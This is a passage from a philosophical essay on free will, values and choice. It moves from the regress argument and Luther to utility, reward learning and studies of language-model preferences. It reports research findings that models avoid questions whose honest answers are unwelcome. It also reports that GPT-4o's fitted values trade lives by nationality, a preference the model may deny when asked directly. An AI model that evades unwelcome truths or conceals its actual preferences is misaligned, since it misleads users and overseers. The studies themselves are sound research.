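4. She must then be responsible for those earlier preferences too, which requires a still earlier choice, and so on.
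5. Nobody can have made infinitely many such choices. Everyone starts with a heredity and early experiences that they did not choose.

Edwards had argued that a free choice would need an endless series of earlier choices, and Strawson argued the same about the values behind choices. The argument does not depend on whether determinism is true. If chance helped make someone generous, she is no more responsible for the chance event than for her genes. Strawson used "ultimate responsibility" to mean the kind that would make it fair to reward some people in heaven and torment others in hell.

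The first step resembles the universality claim, although "the way she is" covers more than a person's values. Campbell and Kane would question this step because they hold that the way a person is can leave some of her choices open. Most critics instead reject the second step, arguing that people can be responsible for what they do without having made themselves the way they are.

Hobart had already given this answer in 1934. He wrote that nobody blames a man for making his character, only for what he does. To create his original self, the man would have had to exist before it. And if we praised him for making himself a fine original character, we would be crediting him with an even earlier one. Hobart compared the past to the soil of an orchard. The earth bears apples by bearing apple trees, and it is still true that the trees bear the apples.

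The American writer on artificial intelligence Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar answer in *The Ultimate Source* (2008). He imagined someone who hesitates in front of a burning orphanage and then runs in to save a child. Her parents taught her to help people, and without that teaching she might have stayed outside. Yudkowsky denied that this makes the decision her parents' and not hers, because events have many causes and there is no single true one. He also pointed out that her present self "screens off" her upbringing, which means that

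P(rescue | present self and upbringing) = P(rescue | present self)

If we know exactly what her brain is like as she stands there, learning about her parents won't help us predict what she will do, because her upbringing affects the rescue only through how it shaped her.

Yudkowsky also considered how much control a person would need to be the ultimate source of her actions. Even the complete control that novelists have over their characters' lives, including their childhoods, would not be enough, because a novelist's own past shapes what she writes. The person would have to choose her whole past without already having been influenced by it, which he thought she couldn't do even with a time machine. He concluded that feeling free shouldn't be taken as evidence that she is the ultimate source of her actions. In his view, people feel free when they believe they could carry out any of several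 actions and are still working out which one they will take.

Strawson agrees that nobody can create herself, so the dispute is about whether people must have created themselves to deserve anything. Screening off does not settle this. If a surgeon secretly gave the rescuer her courage and kindness the night before, or gave an arsonist his love of fire, their present brains would screen off the surgeon just as other people's brains screen off their parents. Yet many people would hesitate to blame the arsonist. Watson admits that his own theory of freedom, like Frankfurt's, has trouble with brainwashing and indoctrination. Compatibilists can reply that ordinary upbringing usually leaves people able to question their values, while the surgery might not. But this reply makes responsibility depend partly on how people came by their values, which Hobart thought was irrelevant.

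Galen Strawson's father, P. F. Strawson, took a different approach in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". He observed that we stop resenting someone because we learn that she did not know we were there, or that she is too ill for ordinary relationships, not because we have accepted a theory about causes. He thought that gratitude and resentment are part of human life and need no justification from outside it. But Waller notes that people tend to soften their judgement of an offender when they hear that he suffered terrible neglect as a child, even though his crime still expressed ill will. This suggests that ordinary people partly share the intuition behind the regress.

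The regress is a good argument that nobody deserves eternal torment. It is a much weaker argument against ordinary blame, because a woman can blame her brother for forgetting their mother's birthday without supposing that he created himself.

### Luther's refusal

At an assembly in the German city of Worms in 1521, Martin Luther refused to take back his criticisms of the Catholic Church. He is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." His refusal is a good candidate for a choice necessitated by the agent's values.

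In 1984, Daniel Dennett used the example of Martin Luther to argue that free will does not require being able to do otherwise. Luther was taking full responsibility for his stand, not making an excuse, and the fact that he couldn't have done anything else doesn't make us think less of him for it.

In "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980), the American philosopher Susan Wolf argued that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who can't help doing right for good reasons has this ability and can deserve praise, but someone whose upbringing left him unable to see or do what is right lacks it and doesn't deserve blame. On this view, Luther deserved praise if he was right and saw why, even if he had no alternative, but he wasn't to blame if he was wrong and could not have seen it. Catholics and Protestants would then have to settle their theological dispute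 before they could agree on whether he was responsible, which seems strange. Compatibilists who accept the reasoning about praise also need to explain why it shouldn't apply to a villain who says with equal conviction that he can do no other.

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. For List, free will requires that a person can act on goals and beliefs, has more than one course of action open to him, and controls his actions through his own mental states. On this account, Luther still had the option to recant, and his values explain why he rejected it.

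List is a compatibilist, so he has to explain how Luther could have had two options in a deterministic world. He answers that what is possible for an agent differs from what is physically possible. Suppose that Luther's state of mind, as a psychologist would describe it, fits two arrangements of his brain, one that leads him to stand firm and one that leads him to recant. Physics then fixes what he does, because his brain is in only one of them, but the psychological description leaves both options open. Kokko likewise argues that a choice can be undetermined at one level of description and determined at another.

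This works only if some arrangement of Luther's brain that fits the description would lead him to recant. A full description of his state of mind would include how firmly he held his convictions, and perhaps no arrangement that fits it would lead him to recant. List would then need a looser sense of "could", such as Hobart's, on which Luther could have recanted because he would have done so if he had wanted to.

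Campbell and Kane could give Luther credit without deciding whether he had an alternative that day. Campbell thought that when we praise a man who "could no other", we are praising the earlier acts that formed his character. Kane would look for earlier self-forming choices. When the assembly first asked Luther to recant, he requested a day to think it over, which fits the idea that the matter was still open shortly before he refused.

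### Sapolsky, Mitchell and their critics

Compatibilism is the majority view among academic philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023, about 59 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent favoured libertarianism and 11 per cent thought there is no free will. In the first survey, in 2009, compatibilism had the same share and libertarianism had about 14 per cent.

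In 2023, two scientists published books on free will for general readers. In *Determined*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argued that nobody has free will. He traced an act back from the neurons that fired a second earlier to the person's hormones that day, her adolescence, childhood and genes, and the culture of her ancestors. He challenged believers in free will to show him a neuron whose activity was not influenced by any of these factors. In *Free Agents*, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell argued that evolution has produced organisms that act for reasons of their own. He thinks that physics at the lowest level leaves some outcomes open, and that a living thing's organisation, including its goals, can determine which of them occur.

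Sapolsky's evidence supports Galen Strawson's claim that people do not make themselves, but neither that evidence nor any experiment on neurons could support the claim that people must make themselves to be responsible. Fischer made much the same complaint in a review of *Determined*, because most compatibilists never supposed that any neuron acts independently of its past.

Mitchell faces the same problem as Kane. If an organism's goals settle what physics leaves open, then physics and its goals together determine its choices. If they don't, part of the outcome is luck. In the first case, Mitchell's view is close to the universality claim, and Hobart would have called those choices free.

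List replies that sceptics such as Sapolsky set too high a standard for free will. A judge who distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker does not require the criminal to have controlled everything that formed his character. List adds that economists, historians and anthropologists all explain what people do by treating them as agents who choose between options. Without this approach, we would have to explain human behaviour as we explain the movement of air molecules. This is a good reason to believe that people make choices and that their values help explain those choices. It is a weaker reason to believe that people deserve praise or blame, since an economist can explain why someone robbed a bank without judging whether he should suffer for it.

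Kokko tries to justify holding people responsible by its purpose, which he takes to be guiding behaviour. On this view, it makes sense to punish only people who can respond to reasons, because the threat of punishment can't guide anyone else. Sapolsky accepts that society must restrain dangerous people, but he compares this to taking a car with faulty brakes off the road, and he would still deny that anyone deserves punishment.

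## Choice and values in artificial agents

A program that drives a car may have something like values. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) use a standard textbook example of a robot taxi that scores possible routes by time, cost and comfort, then follows the route with the highest score. If its scores are its values, then its values determine its choices, because an engineer designed it that way.

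### Taking the highest score

A program that is uncertain about what will happen can score each action by its expected utility,

E(a) = Σ p(o | a) U(o)

where U(o) is the utility of an outcome, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given action a, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Adlam and colleagues apply this to someone who could walk to campus or take the bus. Exercise is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth −10, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking then scores 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus scores 0, a program that advises her by this rule will recommend the bus. If the chance of rain falls to 0.2, walking scores 3 and the program will recommend walking, although the utilities are the same as before. So even here, utilities fix the choice only together with beliefs, as Hausman said about people.

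When two options tie, the program needs another way to choose between them. Programmers often have it take whichever comes first on its list, so the order of the list determines the choice. The case is like that of the shopper with two cans, except that anyone can check for a hidden preference by reading the code.

Apart from ties, the values of such a program determine its every choice in the strongest sense of "determine". But those values usually come from somebody else. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) describes how a self-driving car selects its path. The planning program adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, no one claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

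### Adding chance

Many programs draw their choices at random, but in such a way that better options come up more often. A common method is the softmax rule,

P(a) = exp(U(a)/T) / Σ exp(U(b)/T)

which is the economists' formula for noisy choices with one addition, a number T called the temperature. Suppose two options have utilities of 2.0 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the program takes the better one about 62 per cent of the time. At 0.1 it does so about 99 per cent of the time, and as T approaches 0 it becomes a program that always takes the highest score.

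Suppose that the temperature is 1 and the program takes the option worth 1.5. Its utilities explain much about this choice, since a third option worth −10 would have come up only about four times in a million. But the random number, not the utilities, explains why the program took this option *instead of* the better one. Most computers calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number, so something may well have necessitated the outcome, but the utilities didn't. Kane's example of the businesswoman raises the same difficulty.

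One could call the rarer outcome a mistake, but designers often add randomness on purpose, for instance so that a program will try things it would otherwise never learn about. A defender of the universality claim could even count variety among the program's values. The softmax probabilities are exactly the ones that maximise

Σ P(a) U(a) + T × H

where H, the entropy, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the options. On this description the program's values fix the probabilities completely, but they still leave the draw open, as with the students who paid for a coin flip.

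The rarer outcome is the program's own in the sense that nothing outside the program interfered. Adlam and colleagues allow that an agent may select partly, but not entirely, at random. So if picking counts as choosing, the program's values influenced this choice but did not determine it.

### What reward leaves behind

Most recent AI systems contain no list of utilities that a programmer could look up, because developers train them instead of writing out their rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, and the training procedure works out a reward and adjusts the program's internal numbers, or parameters. One simple rule changes the parameters θ by

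Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the program takes action a in situation s, r is the reward, and α sets the step size. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. When training ends, the developers can delete the reward function without changing how the program behaves.

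Training produces a policy, which may or may not include anything like a desire for what earned the reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program they had trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. They had rewarded the program for reaching the coin, but when they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, where the coin used to be. Other trained programs, including many that play games, store estimates of future reward and use them to choose, so one has to examine each system separately.

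Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are even less like the robot taxi. A language model computes how probable each word or word fragment is as the next piece of a text, and usually a softmax rule then draws one. The scores in the formula are not utilities here, since a word can score highly just because it is common. Developers often adjust the model with a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values. If a language model has values, researchers have to look for them in its behavior.

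### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika and colleagues looked for them with forced choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer which of two they would prefer. They repeated most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome that varies around an average μ with a spread σ, so that

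P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.5 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 64 per cent of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like Ben's tea, coffee and milk. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly. When they posed open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the utilities reflect something real about the models, though they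 fail to predict many answers.

Sometimes a model answered "A" whichever outcome was labeled "A". Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it, and found that the utilities they estimated predicted new choices much better when they averaged over both orders. But averaging would also help if the preference for "A" were a bias that overrides weak preferences. In either case, the letter determines the answer, much as list order breaks a tie for the robot taxi.

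Older studies gave language models questionnaires designed for people. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews several whose results changed with the prompt language, response format, question order or answer options. Mazeika and colleagues got more stable results, with utilities for GPT-4o that stayed much the same across seven languages and several phrasings.

### Whether the utilities carry over

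A utility function that fits one set of answers may not fit the next. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this on newer models using 100 "ladders". Each ladder consists of seven versions of a statement from Mazeika and colleagues, ordered from worst to best by weakening or strengthening whatever makes the statement worth choosing. The models chose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model with a stable utility for whatever varies should never choose a better version less often than a worse one when the alternative is the same.

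Asked to compare two versions directly, the models chose the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. Against the outside statements, however, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step series were free of reversals. A model might choose version five over version four and yet choose version four more often against a third statement. The GPT-5.4 family shows how much depended on whether the model generated a stretch of reasoning before it answered:

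| Series without a reversal | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every model size, but the largest model was not the most coherent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning.

A rising series fails the test if it dips even once, however slightly, but a flat series passes. Opus 4.6's average curve was nearly flat, so its high score may come partly from answers that hardly responded to the improvements. Still, the reversals are evidence against treating the fitted utilities as a stable value system that guides every choice the models make.

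### Doing the chosen task

The answers in these experiments had no consequences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models begin the task they had chosen. The newest were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer releases have since overtaken. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and the difference was greater in more capable models.

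In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect would lower a question's chance of being chosen from one in two to about one in seven. They nearly always favoured questions that Wang and colleagues had written to elicit the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they like, which is mostly contemplative essays.

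Cycles were rarer in more capable models, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues but fits poorly with the ladders. This may be partly because some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second, which produces cycles by itself. When Wang and colleagues excluded those models, the trend for questions weakened, and the trend for occupational tasks was no longer statistically significant.

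Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because developers had no obvious reason to train a dislike of alphabetical sorting into a product that people buy to do tedious work. But the researchers had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not tell where the preferences came from. Learning from text by people who find sorting dull may be enough to produce the dislike.

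### Stated values and chosen actions

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares how two models ranked the values they claimed to act on with a ranking based on the actions they chose in written dilemmas. The correlation between the rankings, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For both models, privacy ranked fourteenth in the claims and first in the dilemmas. The chosen actions were also more consistent across contexts than the claims were across wordings of the question. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists other studies that found similar gaps.

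These models ranked values in one set of prompts and chose actions in another, so the gap between their rankings and their choices may only show that their general claims have little to do with what they choose. Weakness of will would require a model to act against a judgment it holds at the time, as the smoker at the party did when she lit the cigarette while judging that she should refuse.

The dilemmas were also hypothetical. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) likewise compared answers about general principles with choices in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that telling a model about a runaway trolley doesn't give it an actual choice to make.

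A harder test is whether a model will work for what it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly, in return for better work. The models did no better than when they were offered outcomes they had ranked low, or nothing. Perhaps they were already doing their best, or did not treat the offer as real. But if a preference affects only a model's answers to questions about preferences, there is little reason to call it a motive.

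### Picking up somebody else's values

An assistant that acts for a person has to infer what that person cares about. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how nine models do this. A model reads about a user who always prefers, for example, an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The test then swaps the writing styles, and the model must predict whether the user will choose the tool that avoids harm and writes informally or the one that is fair and writes formally.

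Versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 followed the deeper value in only 30 per cent of cases, and all of them did so less often than chance. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made no real difference. These are older models, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

The examples don't show whether the user cared about harm or about formality, so a prediction based on formality isn't simply an error. Better evidence comes from a follow-up in which Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to go by the deeper value, and the rate at which they did so rose only to 33 per cent. An assistant like this could let its picture of the user's values determine every choice and still book her a doctor who dresses formally but never explains anything.

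### Three conditions for free will

None of this settles whether such systems choose freely. List would apply to an AI system the three conditions he applied to Luther: intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and causal control of its actions through its own goals and beliefs. His test for causal control is whether a mental state makes the difference to an action, meaning that the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in other, similar circumstances. Suppose a program's goal is to buy the train ticket with the lowest fare. It should buy a different ticket if we change the goal to the shortest journey, but the same ticket if we only reorder the list of trains. List doesn't discuss the experiments on order and wording, but they bear directly on his account, because a model that switches its choice when the options are reordered fails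 the second half of the test, at least for that choice.

List does not require the program to be unpredictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. For the reason he gave about Luther's brain, he also thinks a system's deterministic code is irrelevant if the best explanation of its behaviour describes it as an agent with options.

List would ascribe free will to a system only where treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. This excludes a chess computer that considers the legal moves and plays the one that scores highest. Although that sounds like choosing, we can describe the computer equally well as a device that turns each position into the next by a fixed rule, without mentioning options or goals.

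List's exclusion of the chess computer is open to question. He concedes in a note that if stating the fixed rule requires the program's objective function, we may still be using the language of choice. In practice, nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves from its circuits, but predictions such as "it will protect its queen" are often correct. List can answer that free will comes in degrees and that a chess program has very little. But if he is right to exclude it altogether, the chess computer is another problem for the identity claim, because its scores determine every move and it makes no free choice. A defender of the claim would have to say that the computer chooses unfreely, or that its scores are not values.

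### Martela and the sceptics

List leaves open whether any current system qualifies. In 2025 the philosopher Frank Martela used List's conditions to argue that agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will. One of his examples is Voyager, a program that uses a language model to set itself tasks and carry them out in the computer game Minecraft. List is sympathetic to the approach but objects to the word "functional", because it suggests a lesser kind of free will than some physical kind, and he thinks there is only one kind.

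Martela's case is strongest for intentional agency, since it is hard to explain what such a program is doing without mentioning its goals. Success at a game doesn't provide the evidence needed to show causal control. To get that evidence, someone would have to change only the program's goals, and then change only irrelevant details.

Other philosophers think these conditions are too weak. Sven Nyholm holds that because people start, supervise and manage what such machines do, we should see the machines as partners in human action. List replies that a system waiting for instructions is like a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. Keith Farnsworth argued in 2017 that robots lack free will mainly because, unlike organisms, they are not wholes in Kant's sense, meaning wholes whose parts exist for and by means of one another.

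A related objection is that a machine's goals come from its developers, so it never acts on values of its own. The same reasoning would imply that people never act on their own values, because Galen Strawson's regress argument shows that they didn't choose their original values either. A stronger version of the objection is that people can come to question a value after living by it for years. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can criticise its values in a conversation, but doing so doesn't change those parameters.

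Some sceptics also require consciousness. List defines free will by what an observer can establish about a system's goals and control, whereas consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be that system, so he thinks that one could in principle exist without the other. A sceptic can reply that a being that feels nothing has no values, because nothing matters to it. This is a reasonable view of values, though it is narrower than Davidson's notion of a motive. Anyone who holds it must either deny that unconscious machines choose or accept that values do not determine every choice.

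### Passing hard choices to people

Ruth Chang, who introduced parity, proposes that machines recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In a passage that Kangyu Wang quotes, she complains that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices". On her view, a machine that settles such a choice by itself deprives people of the chance to create a reason by committing to an option.

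Kangyu Wang agrees about the gap and explains why it arises. Suppose a program must choose between a holiday in Barcelona, which has the better architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. If it combines architecture and cost into one score, it will always find that one city is better or that they are exactly equal. It could instead list every option that no other option beats in all respects. Both cities would be on that list, but so would many pairs between which nobody would hesitate, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

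Asking a person whenever two scores are close would not limit the questions to hard choices. Lisbon at €600 and the same trip at €590 have close scores, but the choice between them is easy. Language models can at least label a choice as hard, but most of the experiments described above accepted only one of two options as an answer, so they could not show whether a model treated two outcomes as incomparable or as equal.

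Handing the choice to a person is also sometimes impractical. A self-driving car selects a path many times a second, and its passenger can't deliberate about each one. Wang considers letting machines resolve hard choices by revising their own objectives, as he and Chang think people do. He doubts that current systems have the autonomy for this, and giving them that autonomy would mean accepting objectives that nobody had approved.

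The proposal works better where there is time. It doesn't depend on Chang's theory, because people may reasonably want to settle such comparisons themselves even if Elson is right that they are only vague. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used American records to simulate hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. Sharing organs over greater distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it adds transport time and risk to the organ. The computer discarded the rules that were worse in every respect and plotted the trade-offs among the rest. The researchers left the choice among those to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a rule, a program can use weights that people chose to rank the patients for each liver as it arrives.
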